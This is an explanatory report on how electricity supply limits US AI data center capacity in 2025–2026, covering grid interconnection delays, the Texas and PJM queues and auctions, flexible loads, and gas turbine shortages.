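# Electricity supply as a limit on US AI computing capacity in 2025 and 2026

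## What does an AI data center need from the power system, and when is electricity the binding constraint?

An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings full of computers that train artificial-intelligence models and run them for users. Most of this work is done on specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of them. A site of that size needs about as much electricity as a large city. In 2025 and 2026, many companies, analysts and officials said electricity had become the limit on AI computing in the United States, because developers could buy chips and raise money faster than they could get power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing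 capacity. Whether that is right depends on what "binding" means and which shortage is meant.

### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity. Engineers measure it in watts, and for data centers in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Seattle's average draw is also roughly 1 GW, since the city uses about 9 TWh a year according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

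Some comparisons between data centers and homes are inconsistent because they confuse average and peak draw. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates 1 GW with around a million American homes, while Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) equates 1.2 GW with only 313,000. The first figure fits a home's average draw, which is about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) based on the household figure in Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The second implies nearly 4 kW per home, which is plausible only during an hour of high use.

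A utility needs enough wires and power plants to cover the hour of highest demand. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that all US data centers, AI or not, used 192 TWh in 2024, an average of about 22 GW and 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW, but they calculate that data centers would need 148 GW of grid connections to use it. That is twice the average because they assume data centers use about half of the connection capacity they request, as operators leave margins for backup and maintenance. They caution that the 148 GW is a rough figure because usage of connections is poorly documented.

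A site's size can be given as IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can draw, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power when a site runs at its peak. Smith and colleagues model a ratio of 1.145 for AI facilities in 2024, but that is a yearly average, which is lower than the peak because cooling uses the most power on the hottest days. Epoch AI earlier estimated the peak ratio at 1.4, the average of two industry figures. Using 1.4 instead of 1.3 would change the results below by about 7%.

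### From a gigawatt to a number of chips

The conversion below shows how much computing 1 GW of facility power supports. It uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet-sized rack of 72 GPUs that was a standard product for large AI sites in 2026.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | starting point | 1,000 MW |
| IT power | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 | about 770 MW |
| Power for the server racks | 770 MW ÷ 1.14 | about 675 MW |
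| Number of racks | 675 MW ÷ 135 kW | about 5,000 |
| Number of GPUs | 5,000 × 72 | about 360,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 360,000 × 2.5 | about 900,000 |

The divisor of 1.14 is Epoch AI's allowance for equipment outside the servers, such as the switches that link them. It comes from an Nvidia reference design for the previous rack generation. The 135 kW is the rack's rated power in a product guide from the computer maker Lenovo, which also warns of peaks up to 155 kW. A designer who planned for every rack to peak at once would fit only about 313,000 GPUs.

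The last row uses H100-equivalents to compare chips of different generations. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists the GB300 rack at 360 quadrillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, or 5 quadrillion per GPU. An H100 performs about 2 quadrillion on the same basis.

Real sites come close to this. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, cites a plan for 400,000 Nvidia GPUs at a 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, or about 333,000 per GW. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per GW of IT power, or a little over 900,000 per GW of facility power, at both Abilene and Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Computing capacity per GW depends on the hardware. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana,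 which Anthropic uses, has about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per GW of IT power.

Chip counts per gigawatt will also become outdated quickly. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* reports that Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, draws about twice the power of its predecessor but does far more work per watt. A gigawatt will therefore support fewer chips but more computing capacity, so H100-equivalents are the safer unit for comparisons over time.

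### Why training needs steady power in one place

Training a model means adjusting it repeatedly on a very large body of data. Thousands of chips each handle part of a step, then exchange results before the next step begins. Designers pack the chips tightly to keep the links between them short and fast. A rack of 72 GPUs occupies about half a square meter and uses more than 100 kW, while Epoch AI gives 10 kW as a common figure for a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so the racks need liquid cooling, which also uses power.

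The load is also long-lasting. The largest training runs now exceed 100 days, according to EPRI, and a developer who has paid for the chips has a financial incentive to keep them running. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capability over a year. For inference (answering users' requests), they assume utilization rises to only 20% by 2030, because operators must install enough machines to meet peak demand. Both figures are based on conversations with industry experts and very little measurement. Epoch AI estimates that average power consumption across whole sites is 60–80% of capacity.

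The size of the largest training runs has grown faster than the power industry is used to. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW; by 2025 xAI was training its Grok models at a site with a peak of around 150 MW. EPRI explains the trend with a simple ratio:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

With compute growing 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, power demand grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a single run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. The white paper calls this an extrapolation, since the three rates influence one another and costs may slow growth before then.

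A single training run can be split across sites. Developers have synchronized training across data centers 15 to 50 miles apart, and greater distances may also work. Splitting a run reduces the power needed at each site but complicates networking and adds points of failure. Inference is easier to spread out because each request needs only a small part of a company's machines.

### Who controls the supply

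The utility is the local company that delivers power to the site, bills the customer and builds the upgrades a new connection requires. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale power market, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest and ERCOT in most of Texas. Grid operators decide which plants run each hour and study how new plants would change power flows on the network. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, large utilities do this work themselves. State regulators, usually public utility commissions, approve the rates utilities charge and the spending behind them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, except on most of the Texas grid. The Energy Department can order power plants to keep running in an emergency and can propose rules to FERC. In 2025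 it proposed rules for large loads, meaning single customers with very high demand, and set the threshold at 20 MW.

### What makes a constraint binding

A developer needs several inputs at once, and having more of one does not make up for the lack of another. As a first approximation:

usable compute = the least of (chips, powered buildings, money)

Each term stands for the computing capacity that one input would support if the others were plentiful. Suppose a company owns chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, has powered buildings for 700,000 and could finance 1.2 million. It can use only 700,000, and more chips would not change that. Another 100 MW of powered buildings would let it use about 90,000 more at once, and further additions would keep helping until it was using all its chips. Powered buildings are therefore the binding constraint, meaning the only input that would immediately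 raise total output if the company had more of it.

The number of powered buildings is limited by whichever is scarcer, finished buildings or electricity at the site. Electricity is the binding constraint only when a building is finished but lacks power. A company whose electrician crews are a year behind has a construction problem, even if its executives describe the result as a lack of power.

The rule applies to each company and site separately, and the national total is the sum of the results. One developer can be short of power in Virginia while another is short of chips in Texas. If chip factories are selling everything they can make, a late grid connection at one site may send chips to another and leave the total almost unchanged. This is a real possibility, because market analysts told Smith and colleagues that the supply of silicon dies, the pieces from which manufacturers assemble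 AI chips, was limiting the market.

Developers can also pay more to get power sooner, which further complicates the rule. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs about $30 billion in capital per GW of facility power, most of it for computing hardware. Its later essay *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) puts the cost of chips at roughly ten times the cost of power. A developer with those costs can pay several times the usual price for electricity and still profit, so a shortage of grid power may raise costs without much reducing computing capacity.

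### Lack of energy, lack of regional capacity, and late power

People who say the United States is short of power for AI may mean that the country as a whole lacks energy, that some regions lack capacity, or that power arrives later than chips. The evidence for these three claims differs considerably.

The claim about national energy is the weakest. CSIS makes the best case for it. Total US generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the growth was wind and solar replacing coal. Planners count only the share of each plant type's capacity that they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM counts 84% for coal, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. Measured this way, US capacity has been flat or falling, and CSIS concludes that the nation has effectively no spare capacity. Epoch AI replies that supply was flat because demand was flat, and notes that real electricity prices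 barely changed over twenty years.

The two positions are less opposed than they look, because CSIS counts capacity in the few hours when demand is highest, and much of the system stands idle the rest of the time. Epoch AI cites a study that found room for about 76 GW of new load if data centers cut their annual use by 0.25%, with the cuts falling in about 85 hours of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a similar result from Duke University, roughly 100 GW without new plants or lines. Epoch AI suspects that such estimates are optimistic, and nobody has tried flexible demand at that scale. Still, with this much unused output for most of the year, the US has a problem with peaks and delivery rather than with its total energy supply.

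The evidence for regional shortages is stronger. CSIS notes that new demand needs matching capacity within the same planning region, and it expects nine states to hold 70% of US data center capacity by 2030. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts a shortfall for the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress. Developers could still build in regions with more spare capacity.

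The claim about timing concerns speed to power, the time from choosing a site to having usable electricity there. It can hold even where energy and capacity are ample, because studies, lines and substations take time. CSIS reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. Epoch AI's November 2025 survey of large AI sites found 1 to 3.6 years between the start of construction and the first gigawatt. If AI servers have a five-year working life, as Smith and colleagues assume, the computing hardware for 1 GW of facility power loses about $340 million in value for each month it sits unused, based on Epoch AI's costs. This version of the claim bears most directly on how much computing was running by a given date. Sources disagree about the length of the delay, which Epoch AI expected to be months, "but not years".

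### Observations that would show electricity binding

Four kinds of evidence would count in favor of the claim, though they are not equally strong.

- Finished chips waiting for power. This is the most direct sign, provided that the chips are not waiting for cooling equipment, network cables or a roof.
- Completed buildings without supply. These separate electricity from construction, which the first observation often cannot do.
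- Developers paying far above grid prices. Such payments show that earlier power is valuable. Since power costs so much less than chips, even a short delay would justify them, and they may mean that the developer has solved the problem.
- Sites chosen for power alone. A developer gives up little by going where the power is: Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a long answer. Even a mild shortage could therefore redraw the map, and this is the weakest of the four.

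## Why does it take years to connect a data center to the grid?

Building the shell of a data center takes 18–24 months in most US markets, while the average wait for grid power is about four years, compared with 12–18 months in 2022. These figures come from Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*, which takes the four-year average from the property firm JLL. Any such average is rough, because most utilities do not publish how long their large customers wait. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a review of connection practices across the country for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found little public information on timelines or costs.

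The best-known figure for the wait, seven years in Northern Virginia, dates from 2024. Dominion Energy, the main utility there, had usually taken three to four years to connect a large customer, and Axios (2024) reported that it was adding one to three more. According to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Power Hookups in Virginia*, the extra time applied only to data centers above 100 MW that Dominion had not yet evaluated. Seven years was therefore the upper end of the range for new, very large requests in the country's most crowded market.

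### One 500 MW request, from application to power

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a site in Texas. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) describes the steps as they stood at the end of 2025, before the state began to study requests in groups. The developer applies to the local transmission utility and states the site's peak demand, the date the developer wants power, and how quickly demand will grow after that. The utility and ERCOT then agree on what to study.

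The study is a series of computer simulations. Engineers add the 500 MW to a model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload and whether the system would recover from a sudden fault. If the grid fails a check, they look for an upgrade that would fix the problem, such as a second line or a new substation. A facilities study then turns the list of upgrades into construction designs with equipment specifications, costs and a schedule, according to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*.

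Kahrl and Frick consider these studies the slowest part of the application process. Dominion Energy's *Dominion Local Plan* (2025) includes one example from Virginia, a new 230-kilovolt connection for a data center in a rural cooperative's territory. Dominion presented the request in October 2023 and its proposed solution in July 2024, a little over eight months later.

The formal review is short by comparison. Under the Texas rules, ERCOT had 10 business days for the preliminary report, which it could extend by 20, and another 10 for the final report. The developer then had 180 days to sign the agreements, post financial security and tell the utility to start building. Utilities generally begin construction only then, so more than a year can pass before anyone orders equipment.

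A 500 MW site needs several large transformers to lower the transmission line's voltage to a level it can use. It also needs high-voltage switchgear, the breakers and switches that cut off a section when something goes wrong. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025. High-voltage switchgear took roughly one to three years, depending on the voltage. Kahrl and Frick list advance purchasing by utilities as one remedy, though a utility that orders early has to guess what its future customers will need.

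Even after construction, ERCOT must add the site to the model its operators use to run the grid, verify its metering and check its effect on stability before the site can switch on. Some of the load may start earlier than the rest. If the existing lines can carry 150 MW, for example, the developer can start with that and add more as the utility finishes each upgrade.

The table below adds up the time these stages take. It combines evidence from two regions, so the total is an illustration and not a forecast for any particular site.

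| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Study and choice of upgrades | 8 months | Virginia case, 2023–2024 |
| Grid operator's review | up to 2 months | ERCOT's deadlines |
| Agreements and security | up to 6 months | ERCOT's 180-day limit |
| Equipment and construction | about 30 months | average transformer wait, mid-2025 |
| Total | about 46 months | |

The total is close to JLL's four-year average. It assumes that the utility does not have to repeat any study or build a long new line, and that crews finish the rest of the work while the transformers are on order. A utility with a suitable transformer in stock could save a year or more. Dominion handles about 10 large requests at a time and caps each at 300 MW, according to News From The States, so the developer would presumably have to split its 500 MW in two there.

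### How a half-empty line can be full

Current heats a power line, making it stretch and sag toward the ground, so engineers give each line a rating, the most power it can safely carry. Planners cannot use the full ratings of all lines at once, because reliability standards require the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of a line, transformer or power plant (the contingency rule, or "N-1").

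In a simplified example, two lines, each rated at 600 MW, supply an area that uses 300 MW at its peak. Adding a 500 MW data center would raise the peak to 800 MW, or 400 MW per line, and a third of the capacity would still be idle. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 800 MW. The utility can therefore guarantee the data center only 300 MW. The remaining 200 MW must wait for another line, unless the developer agrees to reduce its demand when a line fails.

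Real networks are harder to assess because power spreads over every connected path. A new load can overload a line many miles away, and the developer cannot avoid this by contracting with a particular power plant. Eastern Loudoun County, in the heart of Northern Virginia's data center district, reached a transmission limit in 2022. That July, Dominion told data center companies it would delay power for some new facilities by years because its transmission lines could not carry enough. Data Center Frontier's *Dominion Resumes New Connections, But Loudoun Faces Lengthy Power Constraints* (2022) reported that the utility soon resumed connections at a reduced level, and that shortages would probably last until it completed new lines in 2026.

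New high-voltage lines take years to build even where the state wants them. In December 2025, the Texas utility Oncor applied to build a 765-kilovolt line of about 180 miles, part of a planned backbone for the state's western oil region. According to Utility Dive, Oncor expected a decision in June 2026 and, if regulators approved, planned to have the line running by December 2028. Those three years don't include the planning done before the application. Lines that cross several states can take a decade because each state may have to approve the route.

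Texas also has many such projects under way. ERCOT's *System Planning Monthly Status Update* (2026) lists $32.6 billion of transmission projects at stages from engineering through construction, and another $29.0 billion under review. Utilities planned to bring about $7.5 billion of projects into service during 2026. At that rate, they would need more than four years to finish the $32.6 billion group.

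A newer technical problem is that data centers' power electronics can also disconnect them from the grid within moments when the voltage dips, to protect the computers. In July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern US caused about 1,500 MW of data centers to disconnect at once, which briefly raised the grid's frequency. ERCOT reported in June 2026 that four groups of large loads in Texas could together drop more than 3.2 GW in a disturbance. ERCOT now tests how each new data center responds to voltage dips before letting it connect, and has warned developers that they may have to change their designs.

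### Repeated studies and the Texas batch

In the two-line example, 300 MW of guaranteed capacity was available. If a neighboring data center signs an agreement for that capacity first, the utility has to redo the developer's study and may find that none is left. If the neighbor later withdraws, the result changes again. ERCOT says such changes are a common reason for repeated studies. Many Texas requests exceed 1 GW, so a single project can change the results for everyone nearby.

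Utilities have traditionally studied requests one at a time, and each delay affects more projects as the queue grows. The Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of power engineers, recommends studying requests in groups once they pass a set volume. Its *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) also describes many utilities' procedures as ad hoc, with no consistent deadlines, deposits or penalties for late withdrawal. FERC's recent orders on large loads may change these procedures outside Texas.

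In June 2026, Texas's utility commission approved Batch Zero, a group study process for loads of at least 75 MW. *Large Load Development*, from Texas RE, the organization that oversees grid reliability in the state, explains that the number of requests had overwhelmed the old method. ERCOT will now study all qualifying projects together, determine how much load each part of the grid can support, and choose one set of upgrades. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT expects to finish the resulting transmission plan in the fall of 2027.

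The new process stalled on August 3, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking connections and ERCOT paused both Batch Zero and its approvals for large data centers to switch on. ERCOT resumed sorting the applications later that month, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that it had lifted the pause on approvals. The audit reports are due on December 10. More lines or power plants would not have shortened this delay for projects that had otherwise finished the process, because its causes were political and administrative.

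### Why the queues are so much larger than real demand

ERCOT's queue of large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 it had passed 474 GW, about 90% of it from data centers. The total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever served, and three times the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues calculated for all US data centers in 2030. Most of these projects therefore cannot be completed anywhere near the requested schedule.

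Data Center Frontier gives a breakdown for April 2026, when requests totaled 445.8 GW.

| Status in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321.0 | 72% |
| Study under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Studies done and agreements in place | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The last row counts every large load, including cryptocurrency mines, that has started up since ERCOT began tracking them in 2022. This capacity had grown by only about 0.6 GW since November 2025, while requests had nearly doubled. The 22 GW in the middle row is a better guide to near-term projects than the total, though it excludes recent applications from serious developers.

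Ryan McEntush of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz writes in *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (2026) that the queue fills up because developers routinely request connections for a project at several sites, and many have no customer yet. This is rational for each developer, since nobody knows in advance which site will get power first. Requests also cost little compared with a data center. Texas regulators proposed a minimum study fee of $300,000 for loads of 250 MW or more, according to Compute Law Blog, while a 500 MW data center costs around $15 billion at Epoch AI's estimated price per gigawatt. Long waits then encourage more requests, because a developer who expects to wait four years has good reason to apply early and file several requests.

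The extra requests delay the serious ones because planners have to study projects that will never be built, and each withdrawal can force them to repeat other studies. Utilities may also build upgrades that nobody uses, which other customers would pay for through their electricity rates.

Grid operators and utilities have responded with conditions that cost a speculator more than a committed developer:

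- Proof of site control, meaning that the developer owns the land or has a lease or an option on it.
- Deposits and financial security, which the developer may lose if it withdraws late.
- Disclosure of duplicates. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes large customers reveal similar requests that could lead them to change or drop this one, and PJM planned to have its utilities ask the same question from 2026.
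- Deadlines such as ERCOT's 180 days, after which it can cancel an inactive project.

The first results from Texas suggest that such filters remove much of the requested load. In September 2026, ERCOT provisionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top category, "base load", for loads that had already completed earlier studies or met similar criteria. Another 158 projects with 127.9 GW will compete for whatever capacity the group study finds. ERCOT excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW. Some of those may be real projects that missed a deadline or lacked a document, and KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT was still handling disputes. The remaining 194 GW is still about twice the state's record demand, so the filters have probably not gone far enough. Disclosure rules are the least proven of these filters, and Kahrl and Frick found almost no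 information on whether they improve the connection process.

### The separate queue for power plants

New power plants and data centers wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. Both need studies, plants because they add power to the grid and data centers because they draw it, and different organizations often run the two processes. A single figure quoted for "the interconnection queue" often refers to the one for plants, which is older and much better documented.

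At the end of 2025, 2,061 GW of generation and storage was waiting to connect to the US grid, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's July 2026 update. That was 10% less than a year earlier and below the 2023 peak of nearly 2,600 GW. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests during 2025. Requests for gas plants, however, rose 86% to 253 GW, although these plants also face a long wait for turbines.

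Most of this capacity will never be built either. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and 75% had withdrawn. More than 40% of projects withdrew even after signing a connection agreement, so a signed agreement for a data center may not be a firm commitment either. For plants that succeed, the median time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the time to full operation was more than five. In PJM, the total had passed eight years, according to an RMI analysis that Compute Law Blog cites.

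Delays in connecting power plants affect data centers mainly because a region's supply grows too slowly to cover the new demand. If a data center takes four years to connect and a power plant more than five, a region that starts both together will be short of capacity for at least a year. In PJM, electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion for future capacity in a 2025 auction, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* estimates that the cost would have been 63% lower if 30% of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had been operating.

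The other effect is on developers who bring their own power plant. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 20 MW load with 10 MW of solar panels and batteries. A utility may study the load as if it always drew the full 20 MW, while the grid operator studies the panels and batteries as if they always sent out their full 10 MW. Each can then call for upgrades that the combined site would never need. The grid operator SPP, which covers much of the central US, now studies some plants together with the loads they will serve.

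Power plants connect faster in Texas. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, lets a plant start before the utility finishes every upgrade if the plant reduces its output when lines are full. Other grid operators offer a similar option, but developers of 87% of the requested capacity choose the slower, guaranteed connection. The faster one would disqualify their plants from the payments that most grid operators make for being available at peak hours.

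### How PJM ran short of capacity

PJM buys those commitments through auctions, in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year and large customers can offer to reduce demand. Its December 2025 auction covered the year starting in June 2027 and fell short of the target for the first time since the auctions began in 2007. PJM (2025) reported a shortfall of 6,623 MW, although a later PJM document gives 6,517 MW.

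The target follows from a short calculation. PJM forecast a peak of 164,579 MW and wanted installed capacity 20% above that, in case plants broke down or demand was higher than expected. It counts only dependable output, which averages 77.2% of installed capacity:

164,579 MW × 1.20 × 0.772 ≈ 152,400 MW

Power plants and other resources committed 145,777 MW in the auction, which implies a reserve of about 15% instead of 20%. The table compares this auction with the ones before and after it.

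| Year from June | Target (MW) | Committed (MW) | Difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 146,105 | 146,244 | +139 |
| 2027 | 152,400 | 145,777 | −6,623 |
| 2028 | 156,013 | 149,182 | −6,831 |

Supply fell by less than 500 MW between the first two auctions, while the target rose by 6,295 MW. The higher peak forecast accounts for about 4,800 MW of that rise, and a larger safety margin for most of the rest. In *27/28 BRA Results*, PJM's presentation to its members, Langbein (2025) attributed the increase to large loads. In the next auction, held in July 2026, supply grew by about 3,400 MW, but the target rose slightly more (PJM, 2026).

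Part of the shortage may not be real. PJM builds its forecast partly from those of its utilities, which use different criteria for counting projects. Kahrl and Frick note that one utility may count only customers with signed agreements, while another includes early-stage projects and doesn't adjust for duplicates. If speculative projects have inflated the forecast, they have also inflated the target. In January 2026, PJM gave state regulators a chance to review the utilities' additions before it completes the forecast.

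The auction's price cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day also played some part. Only 810 MW of offers came in above it, so accepting them all would still have left a gap of more than 5,800 MW. But PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) raises the concern that a cap can also discourage companies from building plants or offering them in the auction.

A shortfall means that the expected risk of an outage exceeds PJM's standard of one event in ten years. It does not mean that blackouts are certain or that PJM will have too little power on an ordinary day. Its main effect is that PJM can no longer promise every new customer power at all hours without lowering reliability for the others, though it does not physically prevent a data center from connecting. In 2025, PJM proposed leaving some large loads out of its capacity auctions, which would have exempted them from capacity charges,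 and cutting their power first in a shortage. After members objected, PJM's board dropped the exemption but kept the idea of cutting power to these loads first.

### Could flexible data centers connect sooner?

The contingency rule and the PJM target both concern rare conditions, during which a data center could reduce its demand. In the two-line example, it could draw the full 500 MW almost all year and drop to 300 MW only if a line failed during peak local demand. In PJM, a 500 MW data center with guaranteed supply adds about 460 MW to the capacity target, while one that shuts off completely at the peak doesn't have to add anything.

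The 76 GW estimate cited earlier comes from a Duke University study of February 2025. The researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regions, which together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They assumed that each region could always serve as much as its highest past demand, with separate limits for summer and winter. They then added a constant new load and reduced it whenever the total would have passed the limit:

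share of energy cut = total energy above the limit in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

Finally, they increased the new load in each region until this share reached a chosen value. A share of 0.25% gives the 76 GW, and 0.5% gives 98 GW, which the Council on Foreign Relations rounded.

The 0.25% in the first result is a share of energy. Many accounts treat it as a share of time, or about 22 hours a year, but that would be right only if data centers shut down completely during each cut. In the study, the cuts average about a quarter of the new load, so they total about 85 hours a year. An average interruption lasts 1.7 hours. Partial cuts are easier for an operator, who can delay some work or run part of the site on batteries or backup generators.

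The financial case for accepting occasional idle hours to get power sooner looks strong. At the rate calculated earlier, the computing equipment for 500 MW loses about $170 million in value for each month it waits for power. Leaving it idle for the equivalent of 22 full hours a year costs about $5 million. The second figure omits lost revenue and the disruption to training runs, but these would have to be very large to make the idle hours more expensive than the wait.

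The study's main weakness is that it treats each region as a single point, with no transmission lines inside it. It can show that Texas has enough generating capacity at 3 a.m. in April, but not whether a given substation could deliver 500 MW. The spare capacity also may not be where developers want to build. Even at the 0.5% level, the study's estimates are about 18 GW for PJM and 10 GW for Texas, compared with the 66 GW in ERCOT's top category alone. The method also doesn't account for plants closing for maintenance in spring and autumn, when demand is low. The 76 GW is best read as an upper estimate of what existing power plants could support under these rules. It is little guide to how soon any site could connect, because a flexible data center still needs its own substation and transformers.

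Utilities typically study a new load at its maximum demand under the worst conditions, even if the customer has offered to reduce it. As a result, they assign upgrades that a flexible customer might not need. Some grid operators are starting to offer non-firm service, which gives a customer power sooner if the customer agrees that the operator can cut it. SPP proposed a version that would require customers to switch to guaranteed service within five years. In Batch Zero, Texas developers could ask ERCOT to study their projects as controllable loads.

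Kahrl and Frick show how such a service could work in a power market. Ordinary customers want 1,000 MW, flexible data centers want 500 MW, and power plants can supply 1,400 MW. The operator keeps 100 MW in reserve and serves the ordinary customers first, so the data centers receive 300 MW. This design does not limit how often or how long the operator can cut the data centers' supply. That is much harder for developers to accept than cuts of 85 hours a year, and Kahrl and Frick consider it an open question whether they would volunteer.

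Regulators have begun to require flexible power use at large sites. In May 2026, the Texas utility commission approved a 760 MW campus beside an existing gas plant in Freestone County, provided that it can reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT, McEntush reports. Tests of this flexibility have been far smaller. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI took a cluster of 256 GPUs drawing well under 1 MW and cut its power use by 25% for three hours during high demand, while keeping the computing jobs within agreed performance limits.

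## Why are gas turbines sold out for years?

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid can build gas-fired power plants, and regions short of capacity, such as PJM's, need new plants too. Both depend on the same few factories, because GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. On its July results call, GE Vernova (2026) said that by the end of the year it would have sold most of its production through 2030 and more than half of its production for 2031.

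### The machine and the parts that limit output

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding mixture to spin a shaft connected to a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are the large ones designed for power plants. GE Vernova's biggest model for the US grid generates about 430 MW and converts about 43% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

The turbine's exhaust is hot enough to boil water. A combined-cycle plant uses that steam to drive a second turbine, which adds about 50% more power without burning more fuel. Together, the two turbines generate about 640 MW at an efficiency of nearly 64%. Because these plants use so little fuel per megawatt-hour, they often run around the clock, which suits a data center's steady demand. A 1 GW site would need two of these units, plus backup for when one is out of service.

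The blades are among the hardest parts to make. The gas that drives them is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need narrow internal cooling channels and a ceramic coating. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal. Only a few foundries can do this, and they also supply jet engine makers. The rotor needs very large forgings, which also come from only a few suppliers.

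A turbine maker therefore has to secure parts long before it can raise output. In July 2026, GE Vernova already knew what castings and forgings were due in 2027 for an output increase planned for 2028. It also hired workers about a year before it needed them, so they could train beside experienced staff. New factory machines typically take another 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output, according to MarketBeat's automated summary of a December 2026 talk by GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik.

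### Why manufacturers expanded slowly

The gas turbine industry has built too much capacity before. Around 2000, US power companies ordered far more gas plants than the market needed, and they cancelled many of them after electricity prices fell and the energy trader Enron collapsed. A second slump followed in the 2010s as wind and solar power became cheaper. In November 2017, Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business the next month.

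Demand then recovered faster than manufacturing capacity. Mitsubishi Heavy calculates that demand in 2025 was the highest since 2000, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*, which summarizes a Nikkei interview with Takao Tsukui, who heads the company's US business. Tsukui expected world demand to exceed 100 GW again in 2026.

Manufacturers are expanding production, but cautiously. GE Vernova produced about 3 GW a quarter until mid-2026 and planned 5 GW a quarter from July, or 20 GW a year. It aims to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, using its existing factories and covering the cost with customers' down payments. Mitsubishi Heavy plans to double its capacity for large turbines between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, for more than ¥100 billion (about $635 million).

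GE Vernova can also use the extra capacity for overhauls if orders fall. About 130 of its HA turbines, its largest and most efficient type, were running in July 2026, and 325 were either running or under contract. Each needs a major overhaul about every four years. Strazik expects this work to take up part of the new capacity by the mid-2030s, which makes the expansion less risky than the one around 2000.

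### Firm orders and reservations

GE Vernova's published total combines firm orders and slot reservations. A firm order commits the customer to buy particular equipment. With a slot reservation, the customer pays to hold a future place in the production schedule, and can sign before the project is ready. GE Vernova says it does not book an order until the project has a firm path to meeting its schedule, including a gas pipeline and a construction contractor.

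News reports often call the whole total a backlog. For example, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) does so, although less than half of the 116 GW was firm. The split in the table comes from GE Vernova's results calls in January, April and July (GE Vernova, 2026).

| End of | Firm orders (GW) | Reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
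| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

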